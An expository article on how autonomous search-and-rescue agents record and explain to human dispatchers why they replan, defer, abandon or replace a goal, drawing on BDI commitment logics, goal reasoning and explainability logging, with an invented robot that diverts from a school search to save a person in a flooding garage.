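# How autonomous agents in rescue teams explain a change of goal or plan to human operators

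## Rescue teams, dispatchers and agents that change their plans

Search and rescue teams increasingly work with robots and drones, and researchers want these machines to make more of the decisions. In this field, an agent is a robot, drone or program that perceives, decides and acts with some independence. An operator is any human who supervises or works with it. Sometimes an agent postpones or abandons a task it has accepted because it has found something that nobody else on the team has seen. Its teammates then have to judge whether it has a good reason or has broken down, and either way they may have to rearrange their own work. Research on how agents can explain their reasons to teammates began in AI planning and the philosophy of intention, and now includes experiments with people.

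### Who sees what

Rescue work is divided between planners and field workers. In *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search*, Zhou, Twardy and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with eight police officers from five departments in Virginia. They describe incident commanders who plan, coordinate and document a search, and field searchers whose tasks change as clues and eyewitness accounts come in. Authority doesn't always follow this division, since small teams often settle priorities among themselves. Still, most rescues have something like a dispatcher, a person or program that assigns tasks from a central post and does not see the scene directly.

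The dispatcher knows where the units are, which areas they have covered and what callers have reported. A searcher knows the state of one street or stairwell, usually before anyone else does. Each has information the other lacks, and much of it is lost when they communicate.

In a drone exercise in May 2026, agencies in Florida and Missouri photographed sites from the air and sent the images to a central cell in Tallahassee, with software labelling the damage. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* that the pilots, the data manager who ran the software and the emergency managers who received its maps usually had no direct contact with one another. The software marked 35.3% of the road length as damaged, while inspection by eye suggested about 5%, mainly because the road lines on the public map did not line up with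 the photographs. Anyone who routed vehicles by the uncorrected output would have avoided sound roads. Relying on a map from before the disaster can cause the opposite mistake, because it still shows bridges that may have collapsed. After Hurricane Ian in 2022, drone imagery overwhelmed the cellular and satellite links, so data managers carried hard drives to the operations centres.

In the rescues that recent sources describe, people still steer the ground robots. A Carnegie Mellon researcher drove a snake robot through collapsed buildings after the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela*. *Lessons from the Field* (Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues, 2026) describes how operators more than 200 metres away used a robot to open a valve in a burnt-out German chemical plant. They worked without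 the robot's assistance software because the only workable radio link could not support it. Robin Murphy, a founder of disaster robotics, told Donaldson in *Professor Robin Murphy* that institutions have been very slow to adopt ground robots at all. Mixed fleets have progressed further in competitions. In the final of the US defence agency DARPA's Triage Challenge, the winners sent drones and three robot dogs into a staged tornado scene with 54 casualties, according to *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* (Violante, 2026).

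The German mission did include a change of plan. The fire brigade meant to fly a drone indoors to give the robot's operators a second view, but the radio signal did not penetrate the building. Instead, the crew used another drone outside to watch a flowmeter and confirm that gas was moving through the opened valve. People made that decision and could explain it to each other on the spot. Autonomous agents that make such decisions still exist mostly in simulation.

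### The RoboCup Rescue simulation

The standard research example is the RoboCup Rescue Agent Simulation, an annual competition set in a city just after an earthquake. It is modelled on the Kobe earthquake of January 1995, which killed more than 6,000 people. Entrants write the strategies for three kinds of agent: police forces clear blocked roads, fire brigades put out fires, and ambulance teams carry the injured to a refuge. RoboCup's *Agent Simulation* states that a single agent generally cannot solve the problem. The organisers vary the map, the fires, the blockages and the communication available, and release the scenarios at the last minute.

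In the version that *Information-Driven Team Collaboration in RoboCup Rescue* (2025) describes, an ambulance cannot collect a buried civilian until the police have cleared the road and a fire brigade has dug the person out. In some other versions, the ambulances do the digging. Each agent can see at most 100 metres, or less where something blocks the view, and can send voice messages of up to 256 bytes that carry 30 metres.

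The simulation also has dispatchers. *Agent-Based Perception of an Environment in an Emergency Situation* (2008) lists a fire station, a police office and an ambulance centre, which see only their own surroundings and coordinate the other agents by message. In *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (Brameld, Castro and colleagues, 2024), one command centre assigns goals to all the agents and gets information only from their radio messages. On the Kobe map, with 90 agents and 757 buildings, the system created 1,305 goals in 270 time steps, nearly five per step. It can postpone a goal, drop it or interrupt it for a more important one. No human supervisor could follow every such change at that rate, so a person or a program has to select the ones worth reporting.

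A single message can be enough to turn an agent round. The police agents in the 2025 study choose a blockade to clear by scoring the options afresh in every cycle:

score = 0.6 × (Q / Q_best) + 0.3 × (D_max − D) / D_max + 0.1 × (C_max − C) / C_max

Q is the value of clearing the blockade, D the time it takes and C the cost. Q_best is the highest value among the options, and D_max and C_max are the longest time and highest cost. The value triples if there are trapped civilians nearby. As a made-up example, suppose blockades A and B have equal value and cost, but A takes 4 cycles and B takes 10. A scores 0.78 and B scores 0.60, so the agent heads for A. Then it hears of a trapped civilian beside B. B's value triples, which raises Q_best and lowers A's score to 0.38. B still scores 0.60, so the agent changes course. Anyone outside the 30-metre voice range sees only a police vehicle leaving a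 short job for a long one.

Agents with this scheduler and a new message protocol scored 12% to 48% higher than the default agents across four layouts. Because the planning and the messages changed together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from better information. The messages contain an object and its position, but have no field for a reason.

### An invented case: the school and the garage

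The robots, the town and the figures in this case are invented. A dispatcher sends robot R to search a school 10 minutes away. Robot S is already there, waiting for R to help lift a door. Nobody has confirmed any casualties in the school.

On the way, R finds that the bridge on its route has collapsed. The detour takes 35 minutes. R also detects a person in a flooding garage 5 minutes away. The person has about 15 minutes left, and freeing them will take 8 minutes. R goes to the garage first. The dispatcher's map still shows the bridge open and the garage empty.

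| | What R has found | What the dispatcher's map shows |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Collapsed | Open |
| R's travel time to the school | 35 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Garage | One person, water rising | Empty |
| School | No confirmed casualties | No confirmed casualties |

R can reach the garage at minute 5 and have the person out at minute 13, with about two minutes to spare. If it took the detour to the school first, it would arrive at minute 35, long after the person's time had run out. Going to the garage first delays the search of the school, but R would get there by minute 53 even if it had to drive back to its starting point before taking the detour.

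On these figures R's choice looks right, though it rests partly on uncertain information. Fifteen minutes is an estimate, and a school with no confirmed casualties may still have people in it. The dispatcher, meanwhile, sees a robot turn away from a short trip to a waiting teammate and head for an empty building, which looks much like a fault.

### Beliefs, goals, intentions and plans

Much of the research on this problem describes agents in everyday psychological terms that are given fairly strict meanings. A belief is something the agent takes to be true, such as R's belief that the bridge is down, and it may be incomplete or wrong. A goal is a state of affairs the agent has reason to bring about, such as the school being searched or the person being out of the garage. A plan is a course of action for reaching a goal. An intention is a goal or plan the agent has settled on and is acting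 on. When R turned towards the garage, its intention changed, but it still had reason to want the school searched.

*Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes a model with a narrower definition, in which an agent's goals are only the desires it is currently pursuing. Under that definition, the school would stop being one of R's goals as soon as R turned away, which makes it awkward to talk about tasks an agent intends to return to.

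A BDI agent is programmed in terms of beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions. The scheme goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who held that beliefs and desires incline someone to act, while an intention controls what they do. In his account, intentions belong to plans that may still have gaps, so R can decide to search the school before it has worked out how to get through the door. A robot's beliefs and goals are entries in a program that affect what it does next, so describing it this way doesn't require a view on whether it has a mind.

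Explaining an agent's behaviour by its beliefs and goals is attractive because people already explain behaviour this way. Sado and colleagues give the example of a boy who opens a window, either because he believes someone is outside or because he wants to see who it is. R's turn can likewise be explained by a belief, that there is a person in the garage, or by a goal, to get that person out. A purely reactive robot, which responds to stimuli without any model of the world, might also have swerved towards the garage if it had a rule to approach body heat, but it would have no stored goal to cite afterwards.

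A goal-plan tree is a diagram of a goal, the alternative plans that achieve it, and the subgoals and actions of each plan. Part of R's tree could look like this.

- Goal: the school is searched
  - Plan 1, by the bridge: cross the bridge, lift the door with S, search the rooms
  - Plan 2, by the detour: drive round, lift the door with S, search the rooms
- Goal: the person is out of the garage
  - Plan 3: drive to the garage, free the person

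A goal can be achieved through any one of the plans below it, but a plan works only if all its steps succeed. The collapsed bridge therefore rules out plan 1, but R can still achieve the goal through plan 2. If R had taken the detour, it would have changed its plan and kept its goal. Instead, it went to the garage and so acted on a different goal, which leaves the dispatcher with more to find out. Both school plans include lifting the door, which needs both R and S, so R's choice also delays its teammate S, whichever road R takes later.

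The RoboCup police agents use a related structure, a tree of tasks and subtasks with a node where the agent must pick exactly one blockade. Their designers built the tree for scheduling, but it could also help explain an agent's choices, since it contains the options the agent did not choose.

### Explainable agency

Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, named the general problem "explainable agency", by which they mean an autonomous agent's ability to explain its decisions and the reasoning that produced them. In one of their opening examples, which is close to R's situation, a military robot abandons a high-priority goal to pursue another, and its commander asks it to justify the switch. They say such an agent needs four abilities.

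1. It can explain the decisions it made while generating a plan, including the alternatives it considered, its reasons for choosing as it did and what it expected from each option. R would have to be able to cite the detour as well as the garage.
2. It can report which actions it carried out, in more or less detail as the occasion requires, and relate them to its inferences, goals and plans.
3. It can explain how events diverged from the plan and how it adapted. On request it should also propose what would have been better in hindsight, and discuss what it would have done in other situations. The collapsed bridge belongs here.
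4. It can put all this in terms that people find familiar, such as beliefs, goals and activities, whatever format it uses internally. "The bridge is down" meets this requirement, and a changed number in a route table does not.

Langley and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could have all four abilities and still explain itself badly. They wanted people to judge the agent's answers for clarity and suitability. They also suggested a more objective test of whether someone who has talked with the agent can then predict what it will do in a new situation. Their two-page paper is a proposal and reports no system or experiment. They knew of no existing work that met all four requirements. The closest were two earlier programs, for air combat and small military units, which recorded their decisions and could answer questions about them but followed built-in knowledge instead of generating their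 own plans. An agent with all four abilities would need, among other things, a memory of its choices and the reasons for them.

Langley and colleagues considered an agent that receives instructions, carries them out with little or no interaction, and then attends a debriefing, where it gives a summary and answers a supervisor's questions. They thought this far harder than explaining individual choices as they arise. They are probably right as far as length is concerned, because a debriefing may cover hours of activity, while R has one decision to explain.

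A rescue team needs that explanation during the mission, when it is harder to give than in a debriefing. In the first minute after R turns, the dispatcher can still send another robot to the school, give S another task or order R back. An hour later those options are gone, and even a complete and honest explanation would help only with the next rescue. R also has to explain its choice before anyone knows how it turned out, over whatever radio link still works, to a dispatcher whose map contradicts both of R's reasons.

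## What it means to be committed to a goal, to defer it and to abandon it

When R turns away from the school, it may be changing its route, postponing the search or giving it up. These look alike on the dispatcher's screen, but someone else has to search the school only if R has given up. Telling them apart starts with knowing what R was committed to. Commitment here means that an agent keeps an intention until a recognised reason to drop it arises. An agent defers a goal when it stops pursuing it but keeps it for later, and abandons a goal when it drops it with no plan to return.

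### Why intentions resist reconsideration

Bratman (1992), in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gives two reasons why people plan ahead instead of working out at every moment what would be best, and both apply to robots. Deliberation takes time and other resources, so deciding in advance lets earlier thinking guide later conduct. People also have to coordinate with others and with their own later plans. Bratman's intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday helps him arrange his weekend and lets his spouse plan to meet him. S is waiting at the school door for a similar reason, and could not rely on R if R reconsidered where to go at every junction.

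An agent may reasonably carry out a plan that it would have dropped if it had reconsidered. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, which an agent need not act on if the facts turn out to be different. Michael Bratman thinks this comparison overlooks the effort of rethinking a plan, because other plans usually depend on it by then.

Whether new information should make an agent reconsider its plan depends on what the information changes. An agent that comes to believe it can't do what it intends has to reconsider, since it cannot rationally intend what it believes impossible. It has no need to reconsider when it merely finds another reason for its existing plan. Many cases fall in between, as when someone planning to go to the theatre learns that tickets cost more than expected or that a string quartet is playing nearby. Reconsidering is then worthwhile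 only if it would lead to a better choice and the gain would outweigh the effort of thinking again and rearranging other plans. People seldom calculate this and instead rely on habits, which Bratman judges by how well they serve a person in the long run.

R has to reconsider its route because the bridge has collapsed. The person in the garage does not make reconsidering necessary in this strict sense, since R could still search the school. But a life is at stake, so the benefit of reconsidering far outweighs a few seconds of computation and a longer wait for S.

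*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) had already turned these ideas into a design for an agent. A filter discards options that conflict with existing plans, so the agent spends no time on them. An override mechanism lists the problems and opportunities for which the agent should suspend part of a plan and weigh it against the new option, though the agent may still keep the plan. The filter alone would discard a trip to the garage, because it conflicts with driving straight to the school. R considers the trip only if its designers have included an override for, say, any casualty it detects. Without one, R would have driven past the garage instead of making the sudden turn that the dispatcher asked about.

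An override that is too sensitive keeps the agent constantly reconsidering its plans, while one that is not sensitive enough makes it miss important changes. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this trade-off in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where targets worth points appear and vanish. Bold agents finished their current plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones wasted time re-examining sound plans. When it changed fast, cautious agents did better because they noticed sooner that a target had gone or a better one had appeared.

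Those agents worked alone, so the experiments did not test the half of Bratman's argument that concerns coordination. Faster computers have since reduced the time replanning takes, which favours caution, but they haven't reduced the disruption to a teammate who has to rearrange its work.

### When an agent may drop a goal

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines commitment by the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. Its persistent goal has three parts and is written P-GOAL(x, φ) in the notation of *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007). Here x is the agent and φ is a state of affairs, such as the school having been searched. LATER φ means that φ is false now but will be true at some later time, and □¬φ means that φ will never be true.

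1. CHOOSE(x, LATER φ): the agent has chosen that φ should come about.
2. BEL(x, ¬φ): the agent believes that φ hasn't come about yet.
3. BEFORE(BEL(x, φ) ∨ BEL(x, □¬φ), ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER φ)): the agent will not give up that choice before coming to believe either that φ holds or that it never will.

A second version ties the goal to a reason, q, and adds a third release condition, that agent x believes q is false, written BEL(x, ¬q). If q is "the dispatcher wants the school searched", R may drop the goal when the dispatcher cancels the request. Neither version requires R to tell anyone that it has dropped the goal. The team form, called the joint persistent goal, adds that duty.

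All these conditions concern what the agent believes, so it can drop a goal for a good reason that turns out to be false. They also cover goals that are achieved by accident. *GROVE*, Leask's doctoral thesis on how agents revise their intentions, describes a Mars rover whose wheels slip, so that a rock sample falls into the collection bin. The rover should then drop its intention to deposit that rock. If a rock turns out to be the tip of a buried boulder, the rover should give up collecting it. But if a sample falls on the ground, the rover should try to pick it up again, because its goal is still achievable.

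Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, distinguish three degrees of commitment. They all fit one pattern:

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) ⊃ inevitable [ INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U release ]

The symbol ◇ means "at some time", ⊃ means "implies" and U means "until". "Inevitable" means in every possible future, and "optional", which appears below, means in at least one. So an agent that intends φ keeps the intention until the release condition holds.

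| Commitment | Release condition | When R may stop intending to search the school |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) | It believes the search is done |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) | It believes the search is done, or no longer believes it possible |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) | It believes the search is done, or no longer has it as a goal |

A blindly committed R would keep trying to search a school that had burned down. Rao and Georgeff match the single-minded agent with Cohen and Levesque's basic persistent goal, and the open-minded agent with the version that depends on a reason, provided that the agent's beliefs are true. The basic definitions differ when the agent is uncertain. If R doesn't know whether the detour is passable, a single-minded R may drop the goal of searching the school, since it no longer believes that it can get there. Under Cohen and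 Levesque's definition, it has to keep the goal until it positively believes that the search will never happen. Their stricter rule seems safer in a disaster, where robots are often unsure about roads.

Rao and Georgeff also mention an agent that is open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. A dispatcher would probably prefer the reverse, a robot that readily changes its route but is reluctant to change its destination.

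None of these rules lets R abandon the search of the school, because nobody has searched it, R can still get there by the detour, and the dispatcher still wants the search. But a persistent goal requires only that the search happen at some later time, so R may go to the garage first. R may also drive past the garage and leave the person to drown, because the definition does not rank one goal above another.

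Making the reason stricter doesn't solve this. Suppose R's commitment to the school depended on the condition that nobody nearby was in greater danger. Finding the person in the garage would then release R from that commitment, and at minute 13, with the person safe, R would have no reason to go back to the school. R therefore needs a way to keep a goal without pursuing it, and a ranking of its goals.

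The original theory also has difficulty with agents that have two goals at once. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that, under Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention, an agent cannot act on several intentions unless it knows in advance how to interleave all their steps. R doesn't know every step of its detour when it turns towards the garage. Creel and colleagues respond to Singh's objection by distinguishing weak intentions from strong ones. A weak intention is a commitment to bring something about, not necessarily with a full plan. In a strong intention, the agent also believes that a particular course of action will now achieve it. After the turn, R has a strong intention to free the person and a weak intention to search the school, which is a fair formal description of a deferred goal.

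### Four changes that look alike

Research on goal reasoning studies agents that choose and revise their own goals as they act. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, points out that this ability matters when the operator isn't always available, since an operator in constant contact could control the agent directly. It also matters only where nobody can specify the right goal for every situation in advance, since otherwise the agent could look the goal up.

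Roberts, Vattam and colleagues (2014), in *Iterative Goal Refinement for Robotics*, describe a life cycle for goals. The agent formulates a goal, selects it, works out possible plans, commits to one of them and starts carrying it out. It then watches for notable events. An event that affects the goal may lead the agent to correct its picture of the world, but it still has to decide what to do next. It can:

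- repair the plan, keeping most of it;
- re-expand the goal, which means looking for a plan from scratch;
- defer the goal until conditions are better;
- formulate a new goal and abandon the old one in its favour;
- drop the goal, which it can do at any stage.

Repairing and re-expanding both leave the goal in place, so both count here as replanning. That leaves four events that an observer may confuse.

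| Event | What happens to the goal | Reason to give | What the operator may expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replanning | The agent still pursues it | What is wrong with the old plan | The same result, perhaps later |
| Deferring | The agent keeps it for later | What comes first, and what will end the delay | A return at a stated time or after a stated event |
| Abandoning | The agent drops it | The goal is achieved, impossible or no longer wanted | No further work on it by this agent |
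| Replacing | The agent drops it for another goal | Why the old goal no longer applies and the new one does | A different result, and no return to the old goal |

Within a few minutes, R replans because of the bridge, and defers the school and adopts another goal because of the person in the garage. The dispatcher needs both reasons to know when R will arrive. R may not get there until minute 53, but someone who had heard only about the bridge would expect it at minute 35, and someone who had heard only about the garage would expect it at minute 28, allowing 13 minutes for the rescue, 5 to drive back and 10 for the usual route.

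R should abandon the goal of searching the school if another robot reports having searched it. If R learns that everyone has moved from the school to a sports hall, it should replace the goal, because searching the hall rather than the school would now serve the dispatcher's purpose.

An agent can also defer a goal because doing so may help achieve it. *The Rational Selection of Goal Operations and the Integration of Search Strategies* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated underwater robot that has 600 time steps to survey a marine reserve for places where fish gather. Sometimes a remora, a fish that clings to larger animals and vehicles, attaches to the robot and halves its speed. A second remora halves it again. The robot has to choose between continuing the survey and adopting a new goal of dealing with the problem. If it interrupts the survey to restore its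 speed, it may finish sooner, and it can give that as its reason. R has no such reason, because the garage rescue does not help with the school.

Researchers who work on BDI agents usually speak of suspending a goal. *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues) gives a rescue robot as an example of an agent that has to review its decisions in this way, and distinguishes suspended goals from pending, waiting and active ones. An earlier paper by the same group, *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (2008), links resuming a goal to reconsidering the agent's current goals as a whole. At minute 13, then, R should check whether the school still needs searching and whether anything else has become more urgent. The dispatcher can expect R to return but shouldn't count on it until R confirms.

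An agent may also stop a task at someone else's request. *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2007) allows for this as well as for aborts that come from the agent's own deliberation. If the dispatcher cancelled the school search, R would not owe the dispatcher an explanation, but S might still be waiting at the door and need to be told.

### How one new fact can unseat several intentions

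*Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) models an agent with a database of beliefs and a database of intentions, where each intention is an action with a time attached. The two databases are coherent as long as the agent considers it possible to carry out all its intended actions together.

In this model, an agent cannot intend an action if it believes that the action's preconditions are false, but it doesn't have to know that they are true. The paper's household robot, Bobby, can plan to cook for guests without being certain that they will come. If it learns that they won't, it should drop the plan. An agent also expects its intended actions to have their usual results, and builds further plans on those results. Because Bobby intends to buy food, it expects to have food and therefore intends to cook. When it discovers that it has too little money, it loses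 the intention to shop, the expectation of having food and the intention to cook.

R's original plan has the same structure. R intended to cross the bridge, lift the door with S at minute 10 and then search the rooms. It then learns that the bridge is down. It can't cross, so it can't be at the door at minute 10, so it can't search the rooms when it meant to. R drops all three timed intentions because of this one fact, but it keeps the goal and can plan to achieve it later. R can explain the change by reporting that the bridge is down and giving a new arrival time, without a separate reason for each cancelled step. S hasn't heard about the bridge, so it still intends to lift the door at minute 10.

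An agent has to check its intentions together, because it may be able to carry out each one but not all of them. In van Zee and colleagues' example, Bobby can afford either food or cleaning equipment but not both. To handle such cases, they give preconditions to whole sequences of actions. Likewise, R can reach the school by minute 35 or free the person by minute 13, but not both.

When new information arrives, the agent has to revise its databases to keep them coherent. Van Zee and colleagues set out rules for this and prove that any revision that follows them amounts to ranking the possible courses of events and choosing the highest-ranked ones that fit the new information.

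Coherence is a fairly weak test, as they acknowledge. Bobby's two purchases become compatible if it can rob a bank in between, and the databases may then imply that it will. The model also applies only after the agent has decided to accept a new intention. It determines what the agent must then give up, so R can't use it to decide whether to accept the garage rescue.

Leask's model, GROVE, adds the missing preferences. The agent uses its goal-plan tree to find each way of achieving each goal. It then lists the possible orders for carrying out the steps of several plans (interleavings), discards those it can't execute and chooses the one it prefers.

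In R's tree, each plan for the school has three steps and the plan for the garage has two. A school plan and the garage plan can be merged in ten ways without reordering the steps within either, so with two school plans R has 20 interleavings that include both goals. The collapsed bridge rules out ten. Of the ten that use the detour, only one frees the person within 15 minutes: drive to the garage, free the person, drive round to the school, lift the door, search the rooms. R would compare this order with doing only one of the tasks, and would presumably prefer to do both. It defers the school only because the school comes later in the best available order.

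This kind of search takes much more computation as plans get longer, since two plans of ten steps each already have 184,756 interleavings. Leask therefore offers a bounded version that samples possible futures, and states conditions under which it still makes a rational choice. An agent that searches only a sample should be careful about saying "I couldn't do both", because it may only have failed to find a way.

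Leask also departs from strict persistence. He holds that an agent should give up an intention, even one it has partly carried out, if it would prefer to achieve something that conflicts with that intention. An operator can check an agent's claim that a bridge is down by looking at the bridge, but a claim that one goal outranks another depends partly on the agent's preferences, which the operator may not share.

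### A goal deferred again and again

Suppose R frees the person in the garage, then detects another casualty five minutes away, and then another. Each time it has a good reason to put off searching the school. By evening the school is still on R's list and nobody has searched it. R hasn't abandoned the goal by any of the definitions above, but the effect is the same, or worse, because the dispatcher could have sent another robot if R had said it was giving up.

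Logicians anticipated endless deferral, but their axioms do little to prevent this case. Rao and Georgeff's axiom of "no infinite deferral" requires an agent to stop intending, sooner or later, whatever it intends:

INTEND(φ) ⊃ inevitable ◇¬INTEND(φ)

R could satisfy this by searching the school. If R were open-minded, it could also satisfy this by dropping the search as a goal. If R were single-minded, it could wait until the building collapsed and then drop the search as impossible. Creel and colleagues use the same name for the stronger assumption that an agent with a persistent goal will eventually settle on a plan and act on it unless it comes to believe the goal is impossible. This assumption sets no time limit, so R would still satisfy it by setting out next year.

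If an agent ranks goals by expected reward, its best policy can be to defer a goal for ever. In a simplified model, Roberts and colleagues have the agent maximise its total reward while giving less weight to later rewards, and they note that this makes it short-sighted. As an invented example, suppose that searching the school is worth 10 points and that every reward loses 2% of its value for each minute of delay. After the garage, R is up to 40 minutes from the school. Suppose also that small jobs keep turning up, each worth 1 point and taking five minutes. If R goes to the school and then returns to the small jobs, its total is about 8.7. If it only ever does small jobs, its total is about 9.4, so it would never go to the school, even though searching it is worth ten times as much as any small job.

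Roberts and colleagues propose giving the agent a goal memory that stores each goal's priority and its inertia, a measure of how strongly the agent resists changing the goal's current status. Inertia depends partly on how long ago that status last changed and how often it has changed. They leave the exact formula open. If inertia grew with time, a goal that had waited for hours would become harder to revive.

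A designer could instead raise a goal's priority the longer it waits. R would eventually reach the school, but it might pass a known casualty on the way to a building that may be empty. If another robot is free, R could avoid that choice by delegating one of the goals. Kondrakunta and colleagues list delegation among the operations on goals.

A deadline also helps. Suppose the dispatcher wants the school searched by minute 90, the drive takes 40 minutes and the search takes 20. R then has to leave by minute 30. If it takes on another job that would keep it past minute 30, it is abandoning the search, and it can report this while there is still time to send someone else. R should also leave some slack for delays. One version of Bobby puts off shopping for dinner until just before the shop closes, is held up by an open bridge and arrives minutes too late.

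Without a deadline, R can still name an event that will end the delay, such as getting the person out of the garage. If R can't name a time or an event, the dispatcher should treat the school as unassigned, even if R still lists it as deferred.

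## Recording and reconstructing why a goal changed

At minute 14, the dispatcher asks R why it dropped the school. The person is out of the garage by then, so R's current beliefs no longer contain its reason. R now believes the garage is empty, as the dispatcher's map has shown all along. R can answer only if it stored what it believed when it changed its goal. R also needs a record of the goal's status to correct the dispatcher, because it only deferred the school search.

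A useful record includes the event that prompted the change, R's relevant beliefs at that moment and their sources, the options R compared, the rule it used to choose between them, and the status of each goal before and after. For a deferred goal, the record must also include the time or event that will end the delay.

### TriQPAN: five steps for every decision

In some earlier BDI programs, programmers had to write a logging instruction for each decision they thought someone might ask about. These logs could miss decisions that surprised the operator, because the programmers may not have foreseen them either. Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey (2024), in *Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)*, build logging into the way the agent decides, using a design pattern called TriQPAN that divides every decision into five steps. One example is a search drone that has to go home when its battery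 runs low.

1. **Trigger.** An event starts the process. The drone's battery level changes to "low".
2. **Query.** The agent looks up the information it needs, in this case the battery level.
3. **Process.** It applies a rule to the trigger and the information. The drone's rule is to recharge when the battery is low.
4. **Action.** It carries out the response, which may be a movement or an internal change, such as a new belief or goal. The drone makes the base its destination.
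5. **Notify.** It announces what has changed and sends one event containing the trigger, the information it looked up, the criteria and the action. A database stores this event.

The notification from one decision can trigger another. For example, when an agent receives a request to consider a new goal, it looks up its active goals and then adopts or abandons the new one. If it adopts the goal, the notification of that decision starts the process that activates the goal, which leads to the choice of a plan. An operator who asks about the plan can follow the chain back to the original request.

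Each decision must depend only on its trigger and on what the agent looked up, so that the same inputs always produce the same action. An investigator can then rerun a stored decision and check that the resulting action matches the record.

Rodriguez and colleagues built the pattern into SARL, a programming language for agents. The sample output from their drone includes these decisions.

| Event | Drone's destination | Recorded reason |
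|---|---|---|
| Object detected at (92, 73) | (92, 73) | Closest object first |
| Object detected at (25, 47) | (25, 47) | Closest object first |
| Object detected at (52, 27) | Still (25, 47) | Closest object first |
| Object detected at (51, 13) | Still (25, 47) | Closest object first |
| Battery low | Base | Recharge on low battery |
| Object detected at (60, 56) | Still the base | Return to base has priority |

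In the last line, the drone detects a new object but skips it because returning to base has priority. An operator can see this reason, but not whether the drone will come back for the object after recharging. The drone had also accepted the object at (92, 73) as a target, and the output doesn't show whether it had already identified that object, meant to return to it or had given it up.

The recorded reason for going home is a line of text that the programmer typed next to the instruction that changes the destination. If someone later changed the instruction but forgot to update the text, the drone would report the outdated reason every time. Rerunning the decision would confirm the action but would not reveal that the recorded reason was wrong.

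Choices based on numerical scores are easier to reconstruct. In another example, an agent chooses to get coffee from the kitchen and stores the whole calculation. It multiplies 0.3 for bad quality by 1 for no cost and by 1 for an available staff card, which gives 0.3. The better coffee in a colleague's office would have scored 0.5, but the colleague is out, so it scores zero. Anyone can check this calculation, but an operator who sees only "rating 30%" learns little.

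The published version could answer questions about why an agent pursued a goal and why it did or didn't choose a plan. It only partly supported questions about why an agent dropped a goal, and support for questions about why it preferred one goal to another was still planned. The dispatcher's question to R involves both of these last two kinds. The pattern itself can record such changes. Operators can leave a query running so that new decisions appear as the agent makes them.

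### R's log entry

R made two decisions within a few minutes, so the record needs two entries. This invented version adds a row for conflicting information to TriQPAN's five steps. Minute 0 is when R turns.

| | Bridge | Garage |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | R sees that the bridge has collapsed | R detects a person in the garage and rising water |
| Query | Routes to the school: 10 minutes by the bridge, 35 by the detour | Person: about 15 minutes left, 5 minutes to reach, 8 to free. School: 35 minutes away, no confirmed casualties, S waiting |
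| Conflicting information | The dispatcher's map shows the bridge open, but R's observation is newer | The dispatcher's map shows the garage empty, but R's observation is newer |
| Process | Take the fastest passable route | Garage first: person out at minute 13, school by minute 53. School first: arrival at minute 35, too late for the person. Rule: a known casualty in danger comes before a search with no confirmed casualties |
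| Action | Replace the bridge plan with the detour | Adopt the garage rescue, and defer the school search until the person is out |
| Notify | New arrival time: minute 35 | School search deferred because of the garage rescue. New arrival time: by minute 53 |

The garage entry names both goals, so a question about either one can be traced to the same decision. If R had stored only "school search deferred" under the school and "rescue adopted" under the garage, a program answering the dispatcher would have to guess that both entries came from the same decision.

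R should never overwrite an entry. If the water stops rising at minute 9, the estimate of 15 minutes was wrong, but it still explains the turn, so R should record the new estimate in a new entry. The event database that Rodriguez and colleagues use stores each change separately, so that someone can reconstruct the agent's state at any earlier time.

### Reading the log at different levels

The dispatcher doesn't need to see the same events as R's repair engineer. In *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) use one log to generate accounts of an agent's behaviour at three levels. For R, the accounts might look like this.

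| Level | Intended reader | R's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Developer | Belief added: casualty(garage). Goal created: freed(person). Goal suspended: searched(school) |
| Design | System designer | R came to believe that someone was in the garage, formed an intention to free them and suspended the school search |
| Domain | Operator | R is freeing a person from a flooding garage and will search the school afterwards |

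The log records what the agent perceives, the messages it receives, changes to its beliefs, the plans it selects and the progress of its actions. It also records the creation, suspension and removal of goals and intentions, which matter most for explaining a change of commitment. The software turns these low-level events into higher-level ones and explains an event by finding the events that caused it.

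At the implementation level, Yan and colleagues explain an event by the closest goal within the same intention, a rule they call trivial. This works for a question such as why R is driving towards the garage. It would fail for the suspended school search, because the reason for the suspension lies in a different intention, the garage rescue. At the design level, they look for the closest event that caused the one being explained, which suits R better. The prototype covers both levels, but the domain level, meant for people like the dispatcher, remains future work.

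A record of an agent's beliefs needs to include when the agent held each one. In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues compute explanations from a time-stamped trace of what the agent believed, which plans it was following and what it did. Each explanation is a set of factors, which are goals, beliefs or preferences with times attached. Their cleaning robot believes at time 1 that there is no rubbish in front of it and moves on, then believes at time 2 that there is some and picks it up. Without the times, the two beliefs would contradict each other. The published excerpt lists eight factors for that single action, so a later step has to filter them to those that answer the question.

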